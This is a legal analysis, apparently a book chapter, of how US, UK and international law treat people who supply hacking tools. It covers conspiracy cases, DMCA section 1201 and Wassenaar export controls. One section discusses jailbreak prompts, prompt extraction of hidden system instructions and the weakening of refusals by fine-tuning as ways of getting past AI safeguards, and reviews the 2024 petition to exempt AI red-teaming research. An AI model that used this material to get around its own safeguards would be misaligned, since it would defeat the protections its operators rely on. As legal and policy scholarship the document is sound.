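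The main US federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes unauthorised access and damage. It also punishes trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, but has no equivalent offence for software. The United States ratified the Cybercrime Convention in 2006 with a reservation that exempts it from having to ban tools designed to damage data or disrupt systems.

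Prosecutors therefore rely on the old doctrines of conspiracy, which means agreeing with someone else to commit a crime, and aiding and abetting, which means helping with a crime and intending it to succeed. A court can use either to punish a supplier who never broke into anything, but proof that the supplier knew a customer was a criminal is usually not enough.

Two US Supreme Court cases from the 1940s show when selling goods to a criminal makes the seller a conspirator. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), merchants sold sugar, yeast and cans to people who ran illegal stills. The Court held that a seller does not join a conspiracy merely by knowing what the buyer will do with the goods. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a drug company sold morphine by post to a small-town doctor, in quantities far beyond any honest need, and encouraged such orders with bulk discounts. The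 Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy. It reasoned that morphine, unlike sugar, was a restricted product, so unusual sales should alert a seller, and that the company had promoted the trade and profited from it.

Hacking tools fit neither case neatly. They are not ordinary goods like sugar, but there is no federal licence that distinguishes lawful domestic buyers from unlawful ones, as there was for morphine. Prosecutors therefore look for evidence that the seller encouraged unlawful use, for example in how the seller advertised the tool or helped customers use it.

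The United States also has a narrower statute, from wiretapping law. 18 USC 2512 makes it a crime to make, possess, sell or advertise a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The maximum sentence is five years. Phone companies and government contractors are exempt when doing their normal work, but independent researchers have no exemption. The prosecution need not show that the seller wanted anyone to spy, because the test is what the product is good for. German judges rejected a similar reading of "purpose" in 2009.

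In 2014, prosecutors used the statute against Hammad Akbar, whose company sold StealthGenie, a phone app that secretly recorded calls and messages. In its business plan, the company identified people who suspected a partner of cheating as its main market. Akbar pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $500,000. The statute is of little use against hacking tools that don't intercept communications, such as a password cracker that works on a stolen file of hashes.

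### Taylor Huddleston and NanoCore

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, which lets someone control a Windows computer remotely. He sold it for $25 on HackForums, a website popular with novice hackers. Companies use remote-control programs to repair employees' machines, but NanoCore could also record keystrokes, collect saved passwords and secretly switch on a webcam.

He said at first that he had made a cheap tool for people who could not afford the commercial ones. He told forum members not to use it for crime, and when he found customers doing so, he disabled their copies through Net Seal, a licensing system he had also written. Criminals circulated pirated copies that he could not disable.

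The case against Huddleston also concerned Net Seal. One of his customers, a student named Zachary Shames, sold a program for secretly recording keystrokes and used Net Seal to distribute it to some 3,000 people, who infected about 16,000 computers. Because Huddleston was running a service for someone else's spyware, it was harder for him to present himself as the author of a misunderstood administration tool.

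In July 2017 Huddleston pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and admitted that he had intended some customers to use his products for break-ins. A federal judge in Virginia sentenced him to 33 months in prison in February 2018. By then the journalist Kevin Poulsen had made the case well known, partly because nobody accused Huddleston of hacking anyone himself. Because of the plea there was no trial, and a jury might have given more weight to the disabled accounts.

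### Marcus Hutchins and Kronos

Marcus Hutchins is a British security researcher who became famous in May 2017 for halting WannaCry, ransomware that was disrupting hospitals and companies around the world. That August, FBI agents arrested him in Las Vegas, where he had attended a hackers' conference. The charges concerned malware he had written several years earlier, mostly as a teenager.

Hutchins had written a program called UPAS Kit and then much of the code for Kronos, which stole online banking details by inserting false fields into banks' web pages. A partner sold both on criminal forums. No one could plausibly present Kronos as a defensive tool, so its design was much stronger evidence of intention than NanoCore's. Prosecutors also had old chat messages and a recorded call from jail, in which he said he had written code that someone else put into banking malware.

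Prosecutors charged Hutchins with conspiracy, computer fraud and violations of section 2512. His lawyers argued that a "device" must be physical, but Judge J. P. Stadtmueller ruled in early 2019 that it could be software. If other courts agree, the statute covers a good deal of spyware, which Congress did not have in mind when it passed the law in 1968.

Hutchins pleaded guilty in April 2019 to two of the ten counts, one of conspiracy and one under section 2512. In July, Judge Stadtmueller sentenced him to the time he had already served and a year of supervised release, taking into account his youth at the time of the offences and his work against malware since then. These circumstances reduced his sentence but were no defence, because he had intended the crime when he helped to supply the tool.

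### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, which limits how far Congress could go in banning published instructions. How it applies to software is a separate dispute that grew mostly out of copyright law. For ordinary speech, the leading case is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. It held that a state may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker aims to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Publishing a manual that may go unused for years would rarely meet this test.

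A federal appeals court considered such a manual in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a book of instructions for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. A trial judge dismissed the suit under *Brandenburg*, but the appeals court revived it, reasoning that detailed instructions given to help criminals are assistance rather than abstract advocacy. Paladin later settled and stopped selling the book.

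The case gives only limited support to a ban on hacking tools. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the dispute, that it intended criminals to use the book, and hardly any publisher would make that concession again. The court did add that a jury could have inferred this intention from the text and the marketing. But it also suggested that the First Amendment would not allow liability merely because a publisher could foresee misuse. The ruling also came in a civil suit and binds only the federal courts of one region.

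Congress took a similar approach in 1999 to instructions on explosives and weapons of mass destruction. Under 18 USC 842(p), it is a crime to distribute such information intending that it be used for a federal crime of violence, or to give it to a particular person knowing that the person plans such a crime. Expecting that some unknown reader will misuse it is not enough. An American law that applied Britain's belief limb to published exploits or prompts would therefore be open to serious constitutional challenge, and a ban that required intent would be much safer.

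### What proves intention

Suppliers rarely admit their intention before their arrest, so prosecutors infer it from how they did business. Help for individual customers is probably the strongest evidence, because it shows what the supplier knew about a particular use. Colton Grubbs of Kentucky sold LuminosityLink, a remote-control program much like NanoCore, to more than 6,000 people and called it a tool for system administrators. But he also answered buyers' questions about controlling computers without their owners' knowledge. When he learned that the FBI was coming, he hid his laptop and other evidence. In 2018, a court sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

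Advertising can reveal intention almost as clearly, as Akbar's business plan did, but the place of sale is more ambiguous because security professionals read hacking forums too. Huddleston had been a member of HackForums for years before he sold anything there. Features can be ambiguous for a similar reason. A tool that hides from antivirus software is useful to a thief, but also to a tester whose client wants to know whether a hidden intruder would be noticed. A feature that adds a false field to a bank's web page is much harder to explain innocently.

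The most awkward evidence is how a supplier responds to misuse. Huddleston's warnings and disabled accounts suggested that he did not want criminals as customers, but they also proved that he knew he had some. Where the prosecution must show intent, acting on that knowledge generally helps the supplier. Under the British belief limb, it could help to convict them, because a supplier who has repeatedly removed criminals can hardly deny believing that more will come. Such a law gives suppliers a reason not to find out who uses their tools.

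A researcher who posts a program free of charge and never speaks to its users leaves little of this evidence, so American prosecutors would struggle to prove conspiracy or aiding. A British prosecutor could still argue that anyone who posts an effective hacking tool in public must believe that criminals will use it. The researcher would then have to rely on the guidance or on how a court interprets "likely".

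## The American ban on circumvention tools

In the United States, a researcher who publishes a tool with no criminal aim may face more risk from copyright law than from prosecutors. Section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, protects the digital locks on copyrighted works. Congress worried that people could make and spread near-perfect copies on a vast scale, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). It therefore banned circumvention, which means getting past a technical measure that controls access to a protected work, and separately banned trafficking in tools for doing so. Software is itself a copyrighted work, so the section can cover locks on phones and tractors as well as films.

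### Three tests for a banned tool

The trafficking ban has two parts. Section 1201(a)(2) covers tools for getting past measures that control access to a work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Section 1201(b) covers tools for getting past measures that protect the copyright owner's rights, for instance by preventing copying. Both forbid people to make, import, offer to the public or provide a technology, product, service or component that meets any one of three tests:

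- Its maker primarily designed or produced it for circumvention.
- It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention.
- The supplier markets it for circumvention, or knowingly works with someone else who does.

The first test resembles the purpose test in German law, and the third depends on the kind of advertising that American prosecutors use to prove intention. The second has no equivalent in the German or British offences, because it concerns the tool's other uses regardless of the supplier's intention. Its word "commercially" fits free research software poorly, as does the British guidance's question about sales.

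These tests are stricter than an intention test because a supplier can lose even if customers never infringe copyright and the supplier never wanted them to. In 2004 the company 321 Studios argued in a California federal court that customers used its DVD-copying software to back up films they owned. The judge held that how customers used the software was irrelevant to whether the company had broken the law, and ordered it to stop selling the product.

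Most of the risk is civil. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it and for damages of $200 to $2,500 per act or device. The court may reduce the damages if the supplier had no reason to know the conduct was unlawful, but ignorance is not a full defence. The criminal offence is much narrower because it requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A researcher who gives a tool away therefore has little reason to fear prison, but could still face a costly lawsuit.

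### Exemptions that stop short of the tool

Congress wrote a few permanent exemptions into the section. One lets a person studying encryption build a circumvention tool and share it with a collaborator. Another covers security testing, but only with permission from the computer's owner or operator.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt other particular uses through a rulemaking, and each exemption lasts three years. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, first takes evidence and advises the Librarian. According to the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), supporters of an exemption must show that the ban on circumvention is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of a class of works. The first rulemaking, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more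 than two dozen.

Phone jailbreaking has had an exemption since 2010. Jailbreaking in this older sense means bypassing a device's restrictions to install software that the manufacturer does not allow, or to remove software that it does not let the owner delete. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* now also lists televisions, voice assistants and routers. Security researchers won a broad exemption in 2015 for good-faith work to find and fix flaws, provided that they lawfully acquired the device or have permission from the computer's owner or operator.

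These exemptions apply only to the act of circumvention. The Library of Congress (2021) stated that the Librarian has no authority to make exceptions to either trafficking ban. A phone owner can therefore jailbreak a phone lawfully, while the programmer who supplies the software may be breaking the law. Few owners can write such software themselves, so the exemption would be much less useful if the trafficking bans were strictly enforced. In practice, people publish phone jailbreaks openly and manufacturers seldom sue.

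In 2019 Apple sued Corellium, which sold virtual iPhones that security researchers used to look for flaws, and later added a claim that Corellium was trafficking in circumvention tools. A judge ruled in 2020 that Corellium's copying of Apple's software was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. He left the trafficking claim for trial, but the companies settled it the following year.

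### Code as speech

In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two other programmers produced DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. Eric Corley, publisher of the American hacker magazine *2600*, posted it on the magazine's website with an article about it. Eight film studios sued him under the trafficking ban. A judge in New York ordered him to take the program down and stop linking to sites that offered it. A federal appeals court upheld the order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001).

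The appeals court agreed with Corley that code is speech, because programmers can read it and learn from it. But code also makes a computer do something, and the court held that the trafficking ban was aimed at this function and not at any idea the code expressed. It therefore asked only whether the ban served a substantial government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, and found that it did. The studios did not have to show that Corley wanted anyone to pirate a film, so this standard is far easier to meet than the *Brandenburg* test for advocacy of crime.

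Corley's case may matter for jailbreak prompts, which are usually written in ordinary language. The court distinguished code from a recipe or a blueprint, which achieves nothing until a person has understood it and acted on it. Like a recipe, a prompt is readable, but a user can paste it into a chatbot without understanding it, and it takes effect almost as immediately as a program. A court could plausibly treat a ready-made prompt the way it treated DeCSS, and treat a general article about a model's weaknesses as closer to a recipe.

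A second case tested the limits of this reasoning in 2016, when Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, sued the Department of Justice. Green wanted to publish a book on security research that included code for getting past access controls. Huang wanted to distribute a device and its code for decrypting high-definition video so that people could record and edit it.

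In *Green v. Department of Justice*, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in 2022 to block enforcement while the suit continued. The government had conceded that Green's book would not violate the ban, so he faced no real threat of prosecution. The judges thought Huang would probably lose, for much the same reasons that Corley had lost. In August 2024 the court also rejected two broader arguments that section 1201 is unconstitutional on its face. One was that the law suppresses too much lawful speech, and the other was that the exemption process gives the Librarian of Congress the power to license speech.

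Someone could still challenge the law as it applies to a particular publication. The government's concession about Green's book is some comfort to academics who print code to explain a point, but it would not bind a private company that sued an author.

### The 2024 petition on AI research

The ninth round of exemptions was the first to deal with generative AI in detail. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to circumvent protections on AI models in order to study their biases. The Hacking Policy Council, which represents security companies, supported the request. So did the policy firm OpenPolicy, a group called the Joint Academic Researchers, and HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. These supporters widened the request to "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs.

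They argued that researchers have to get around account requirements, limits on how fast a user may send requests, and the safeguards themselves. They also said that fear of section 1201 discouraged this work. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in support of protecting good-faith research on AI, saying that such research can reveal leaks of personal data and systems that produce unsafe or inaccurate outputs.

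None of the three main opponents was an AI developer. ACT, a trade association for app makers, objected that the exemption had no clear limits. The bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared the exemption would cover disc players, since manufacturers were adding AI to them. Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners, said the supporters had not identified any digital lock they needed to break. It argued that the real obstacle was AI companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to change.

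That last objection mattered most. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), staff opened the April 2024 hearing by asking the supporters which works and protective measures they had in mind, and how their activities qualified as circumvention. In August, the supporters offered a fallback in the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter* (2024), saying that if these barriers were not protective measures under the statute, they would welcome an explicit statement to that effect.

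### Why the Register refused

In October 2024, Shira Perlmutter, the Register, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. She first narrowed the request to AI systems that companies run on their own servers, such as ChatGPT, because all the evidence of difficulty concerned those systems. Researchers working on open-weight models had not reported the same trouble, as they could test a downloaded copy without the risk of losing an account. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but objected that section 1201 was not what was hindering it.

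The statute covers a measure only if it ordinarily requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to a work. Circumventing a measure means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure. Perlmutter compared each of the three barriers with these definitions.

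A login system qualifies as an access control, and breaking into one could violate section 1201. But the researchers described opening new accounts after a ban or borrowing a colleague's. Most federal trial courts to consider the question have held that using valid credentials, even without permission, is not circumvention, because the login system is working as designed.

Perlmutter found that rate limits did not meet the definition of an access control because they do not require users to supply anything, only to limit how many requests they send. She added that researchers who space out their requests are complying with the limit, and that OpenAI's own documentation explained how to do it. She considered switching between network addresses a closer question, but found that the limited evidence did not show that it defeated an effective control. She cited a case in which a website had blocked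 traffic from certain internet providers but remained open to visitors from others.

Perlmutter distinguished three kinds of safeguard: separate filters, hidden instructions that the company adds to a user's prompt, and training that teaches the model to refuse. She concluded that none of these effectively controls access to a work, since an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through without any special key or process. One study that the supporters had submitted also found that OpenAI's filters missed 60 per cent of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them.

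Perlmutter also doubted that jailbreak prompts were circumvention. Such a prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but on the evidence before her, the system processed it like any other prompt and the safeguard kept running. She thought that prompts containing seemingly random text came closest to circumvention in the traditional sense, though perhaps not close enough. She had similar doubts about fine-tuning, or training a model further on new data. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but the evidence showed that this also happens by accident, which suggests that the refusals were never an effective lock.

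Perlmutter also found little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. Researchers in one study limited their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts got accounts suspended. They did not mention legal risk. An artist who showed that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce copyrighted pictures was banned twice, opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those accounts as well and kept the fees, but there was no sign that it had threatened a claim under section 1201. Other researchers had published jailbreak studies of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without reporting any obstacle.

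This reasoning is persuasive about the cases on record, but research abandoned out of fear rarely leaves a paper to cite, so asking for specific examples favours the conclusion that nobody was deterred. Perlmutter acknowledged that supporters need not produce a threatening letter. She still gave the lack of examples extra weight because she doubted that a claim would succeed, although a researcher without a lawyer might well not know that.

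The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, supported an exemption. It agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits, but not about every jailbreak. Companies often train a model not to reveal the hidden instructions they give it. In NTIA's view, a researcher who uses a jailbreak prompt to extract those instructions circumvents an access control. This is probably the strongest example for the view that jailbreaking can be circumvention, because the company had already written the hidden text, whereas most jailbreaks produce new text. The Copyright Office's general counsel said that NTIA tends to look at policy while the Office looks at its legal authority, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

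Perlmutter feared that an exemption could even do harm by implying that research without one was illegal. The supporters had in effect received their fallback. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* both presented the refusal as partly good news, and the second noted that researchers who use only these common techniques may not be liable under section 1201.

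### What remains unsettled

The Register's view does not bind a court, and she based it expressly on a limited record. At least one precedent could count against it. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), a federal appeals court in California considered a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically and evaded the game's cheat detector. The court held the seller liable for trafficking because the detector controlled access to the live game world, even though players who used the program did not infringe copyright. An AI company could compare its filter to the cheat detector, but the comparison is imperfect because the detector shut players out of the game, while a filter usually blocks one answer and lets the user carry on.

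The exemption process also does not cover trafficking, so Perlmutter did not rule on supplying jailbreak tools. Her reasoning would still help a supplier accused under section 1201(a)(2), which uses the same definitions as the ban on the act of circumvention. If a prompt does not circumvent an access control, a collection of prompts is hardly a tool for doing so. That argument does not extend to a program that steals or forges credentials, and Microsoft relied partly on section 1201 in its suit against Storm-2139.

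Section 1201(b) poses a less obvious risk. It protects any measure that ordinarily "prevents, restricts, or otherwise limits" the exercise of a copyright owner's rights, whether or not it requires users to supply a key. A copyright owner could argue that this covers safeguards that stop a model from reproducing song lyrics or drawing famous characters, and that a tool marketed for defeating them is therefore illegal. The argument is untested, and it would not apply to safeguards against weapons or malware.

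The law is also unclear on encrypted models. A developer can put an encrypted model on a customer's phone, and decrypting it would clearly be circumvention if copyright protects the model. Perlmutter noted that no one has conclusively settled whether copyright does. The security research exemption might cover someone who decrypts a model on their own phone to look for a security flaw, but Perlmutter declined NTIA's request to say that a biased or otherwise harmful output could count as such a flaw. Even if the exemption applied, it would not let the researcher publish the decryption tool. An ordinary open-weight model raises less of a problem because it is published unencrypted, and Perlmutter's doubts about trained refusals suggest that removing them is not circumvention.

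The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) shows that by 28 October 2026 the Office had grouped the next round's petitions for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its summary does not state whether any of them concerns AI research. The Office intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which met serious opposition and will go through the full process. Supporters of new exemptions must file their evidence by 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due a month later. The deadline for petitions was 24 August 2026, so if nobody had asked for an AI exemption by then, the next regular opportunity will be the 2030 round.

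## Export licences for intrusion software

A company may be free to sell a hacking tool at home and still need a government licence to sell it abroad. Since 2013, an international agreement has called for licences for tools connected with "intrusion software", a term that covers government spyware and many of the exploits that researchers write. The rules can also apply to knowledge, so a researcher may need a licence to explain an exploit to a foreign colleague.

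### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the spyware trade

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export each will control. It succeeded COCOM, a Cold War body that restricted technology exports to communist countries, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. It has 42 members, including the United States, Russia and nearly all of the European Union, and they can change the lists only by consensus. The arrangement does not legally bind its members, so a new entry has legal force only once a state writes it into its own law. A government can still approve a sale that requires a licence.

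*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the 2013 change to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya. Privacy International, a British campaign group, pressed its government to restrict sales of software that could intercept messages and webcam images. Two of the best-known products were FinFisher, from an Anglo-German group, and Remote Control System, from the Italian company Hacking Team. Such companies gave customers a console for building the spyware, getting it onto a target's device and collecting the data.

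In December 2013, Britain and France got two categories added to the dual-use list. The less controversial one covers equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale, and the other covers intrusion software.

### The definition, part by part

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) sets two conditions for intrusion software. The first is that the software was specially designed or modified to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques for making sure that code runs safely. Sandboxing, for example, confines a program to a sealed-off part of the computer.

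The second condition is that the software must either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside. Spyware usually does both. A researcher's exploit often meets this condition too, because the standard way to prove that a flaw exists is to make the vulnerable program start another one, such as the Windows calculator.

The definition of intrusion software excludes debuggers and other reverse-engineering tools, digital rights management software, and software that owners install to track or recover their devices. It probably also excludes a password cracker that works on a copied file of hashes, because the cracker does not have to get past a monitoring tool or countermeasure. Unlike section 202c of the German code, the definition does not mention crime. "Specially designed" refers to a technical function, so an exploit can be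 intrusion software whether it was written for an authorised test or for a spy.

The controls cover any system, equipment or program built or adapted specifically to create intrusion software, deliver it to a target or direct it once it is there. They also cover the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. A spyware company therefore needs a licence to export the console but not the program installed on the target's phone. Analysts who exchange malware samples, and travellers who unknowingly carry an infected phone across a border, do not need a licence either. "Technology" means the specific information needed to develop a product, whether in a manual, a diagram or a training course. Controlling it is a problem for defenders, because they need to know how an exploit works to block it.

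Most AI jailbreaks would not meet this definition. A model's trained refusals are not a technique for making code run safely, and a prompt in plain English is hardly software. A company could argue that a filter on a model's answers is a monitoring tool, but the jailbreak would still have to extract data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. Even then, the prompt would not need a licence, although a program that generated such prompts might.

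### One email under the Wassenaar text

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds an unknown flaw in a web browser, writes an exploit that escapes the browser's sandbox, and emails it to a colleague in Amsterdam. The exploit is intrusion software because it defeats a protective countermeasure and makes the browser run instructions from outside. The Wassenaar list does not cover the code, so the researcher can send it without a licence.

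If the researcher also explains how to make the exploit work reliably, the list covers that explanation as technology for developing intrusion software. It probably doesn't cover a note that only describes the flaw and its cause, at least as American officials read the list in 2015. A program that produces similar exploits automatically is covered as software for generating intrusion software.

The researcher is thus free to send a working exploit but may need a licence to send an explanation of how it works. A skilled recipient could work out much of the explanation from the code, so the control would mainly slow down an honest colleague. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", which could include an email to a foreign graduate student in the next office, or a conversation with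 one.

The explanation would not need an export licence if the colleague were responsible for getting the browser fixed, or if the researcher intended to publish the explanation. The first exemption dates only from 2017 and followed a long dispute that the United States started.

### The American proposal of 2015

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American controls on dual-use exports. In May 2015 it proposed a rule to carry out the 2013 agreement. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions other than for exports to or for the US government. BIS said the controls covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

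BIS also planned to refuse licences by default for any product with "rootkit" or "zero-day exploit" capabilities. A rootkit hides software inside a system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. Applicants would have had to declare such features and hand over the relevant source code on request. BIS promised to treat some applications favourably, including those for most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and expected to issue broad licences. The burden might therefore have been lighter than the text suggested, but exporters had no guarantee of this.

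BIS published a list of questions and answers to reassure researchers. In a formal comment, Bratus (2015), a computer security researcher at Dartmouth College, objected to most of the answers. BIS had said that the controls did not cover exploits but did cover information for making a "controllable exploit" that reliably defeats countermeasures. Bratus replied that researchers make progress by exchanging explanations, and that a software company that receives only a sample exploit may block that one attack and leave the underlying flaw in place. Software companies also give priority to flaws that attackers can exploit reliably, so the controls covered the information these companies most needed.

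The answers also contained some odd distinctions. A toolkit specially designed to generate exploits needed a licence, but the individual exploits inside it did not. BIS said that jailbreaking one's own phone was not an export, but that a commercial tool for delivering phone jailbreaks might be controlled. Antivirus programs use some of the same techniques as rootkits, so it was hard for a company to tell whether its product had a forbidden capability.

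BIS confirmed that there was no exception for transfers within a company. Bratus quoted a hypothetical example from Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies. An American company buys a testing product to check whether a newly announced flaw affects its networks. An administrator at a foreign subsidiary wants to check 3,000 devices but has to wait for an export licence, while criminals can exploit the flaw.

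Bratus warned that the rule could criminalise the kind of work that hackers present at public conferences, but BIS had said that anything released at an open conference was exempt. The objection was stronger for the paid training courses that support many of these conferences, since the teachers do not usually publish their materials.

The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments on the proposal. According to its *Information Security Controls* (2021), many complained that the entries were too broad, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the control on technology "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". The critics included the security companies Symantec and FireEye and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The House oversight committee also criticised the Commerce Department, which withdrew the proposal. In March 2016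 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed from the Wassenaar list.

In December 2016 the other members accepted only minor changes in wording, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity industry remains concerned over Wassenaar Arrangement*. Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman who worked on cybersecurity, said he was "deeply disappointed", and members of both parties urged the incoming Trump administration to keep trying.

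### The changes of 2017

The members reached an agreement in December 2017. Two security professionals, Katie Moussouris and Iain Mulholland, had joined the technical talks in June 2016 to advise the American delegation. Moussouris describes the work in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, published in The Hill.

The most important change exempts technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. Incident response means exchanging necessary information with those dealing with an attack. In the earlier example, the researcher could now explain the exploit to the browser's maker without a licence, but would still need one to explain it to a colleague with a purely academic interest.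 Governments may still check that people relying on the exemption comply with the rules.

A second change narrowed the wording from software that operates or communicates with intrusion software to software for its "command and control". The old wording seemed to cover the sealed environments in which analysts run malware to study it, because these have to communicate with the malware. A third change exempted ordinary software updates authorised by a system's owner or administrator.

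The exemption for disclosure and incident response covers technology but not tools. CyberScoop's report on the agreement attributed to Moussouris the view that researchers doing this work would no longer need a licence to share their tools, which is broader than what the text says. Hinck noted that the definition of intrusion software still included legitimate products that people use for other purposes.

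Moussouris argued that without the changes, paperwork could have delayed the response to an attack like WannaCry by days or weeks. But she wrote that every member except the United States had already put the 2013 controls into national law, so most members had them in force when WannaCry struck in May 2017. She gave no example of the controls delaying a response. Governments may not have enforced the controls against people dealing with an emergency.

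### License Exception ACE

The United States adopted the revised controls through an interim rule in October 2021 and a final rule in May 2022. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, exporters need a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), that covers most ordinary trade. The current version, in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, requires an exporter to check four things.

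ACE depends first on the item being exported. It applies to tools for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software, the related technology, and internet-monitoring equipment. It does not apply to products covered by separate American controls on encryption or covert listening devices.

The second is the destination. ACE is never available for a few countries under the tightest American restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea.

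The third is the end user, meaning the person or organisation that will receive the item. For many countries that raise security or weapons concerns, ACE excludes government end users. The term includes state research institutes, as well as utilities and transport companies in which a government owns at least 25 per cent. For a smaller group of countries, including China and Russia, ACE also excludes private recipients unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies get more favourable treatment.

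The table shows how these rules apply to an unpublished tool for delivering exploits.

| Recipient | Licence needed to report or fix a flaw? | Licence needed for other authorised testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Private company in Germany | No | No |
| Private company in China | No | Yes |
| Bank in China | No | No |
| Government agency in Israel | Yes, unless it is the national incident response team | Yes |

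The fourth check is the end use. ACE does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system or its data without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. A penetration tester has the client's permission, but police who secretly install spyware on a phone do not have the owner's permission. A company would therefore need a licence to sell such spyware even to a friendly government. "Reason to know" resembles the belief limb of the British offence, but its effect is milder because the exporter can still apply for a licence.

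Under this rule, the researcher in Boston can send the explanation to a colleague at a private company in Amsterdam without a licence. The researcher would need a licence to send it to a private company in Shanghai, unless the purpose was to get the browser fixed.

BIS estimated that the rule would lead to only 170 extra licence applications a year, costing exporters a total of $2,520 in paperwork. That figure covers about half an hour for each form, but not the time, and perhaps the legal advice, that a small company needs to work out whether it can use ACE. BIS had no trade data on the new categories, so it estimated 50 of the applications from general figures on technology exports.

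### Why publishing needs no licence

American export controls do not apply to published software or technology, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. According to SLAC's *Publicly Available*, this includes material posted on an open website or presented at a conference that the interested public can attend. The Wassenaar list has a similar concept, "in the public domain". The free version of Metasploit is available to anyone, so its maker needs no licence to offer it abroad, but a company that sells a comparable tool privately may need one.

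A researcher who wants to give an exploit-building tool to one trusted colleague at a private company in China may have to apply for a licence. If the researcher posts the tool online instead, the colleague can download it without a licence, and so can any intelligence service or criminal group. The rule therefore makes the more dangerous act easier. It also fits poorly with coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it.

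Still, one reason for the exclusion is that a licence cannot keep a tool from foreign buyers once anyone can download it. Another is that requiring permission before publication would raise the free-speech objections that Just Security described in earlier disputes over encryption. The exclusion also does little to help spyware companies, because publishing their products would destroy their business.

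The incentive to publish is probably weak. Since 2017, researchers have been able to explain a flaw privately, without a licence, to the people who will fix it, and ACE now covers most other recipients in friendly countries. But a careful researcher with colleagues in China or Russia still has that incentive. A similar control on jailbreak tools would have the same problem. It might require a licence for two red teams to exchange prompts privately, but not for anyone to publish a collection of them.

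### How Europe applies the controls

Intrusion software has been on the EU's control list since 2015. The list applies directly in every member state, but national authorities decide on licences. Most transfers between member states don't need one, so a researcher in Berlin can usually send an exploit and its explanation to Amsterdam without relying on a licence exception such as ACE. To export outside the EU, the exporter must find a general licence that covers the item or apply for an individual one.

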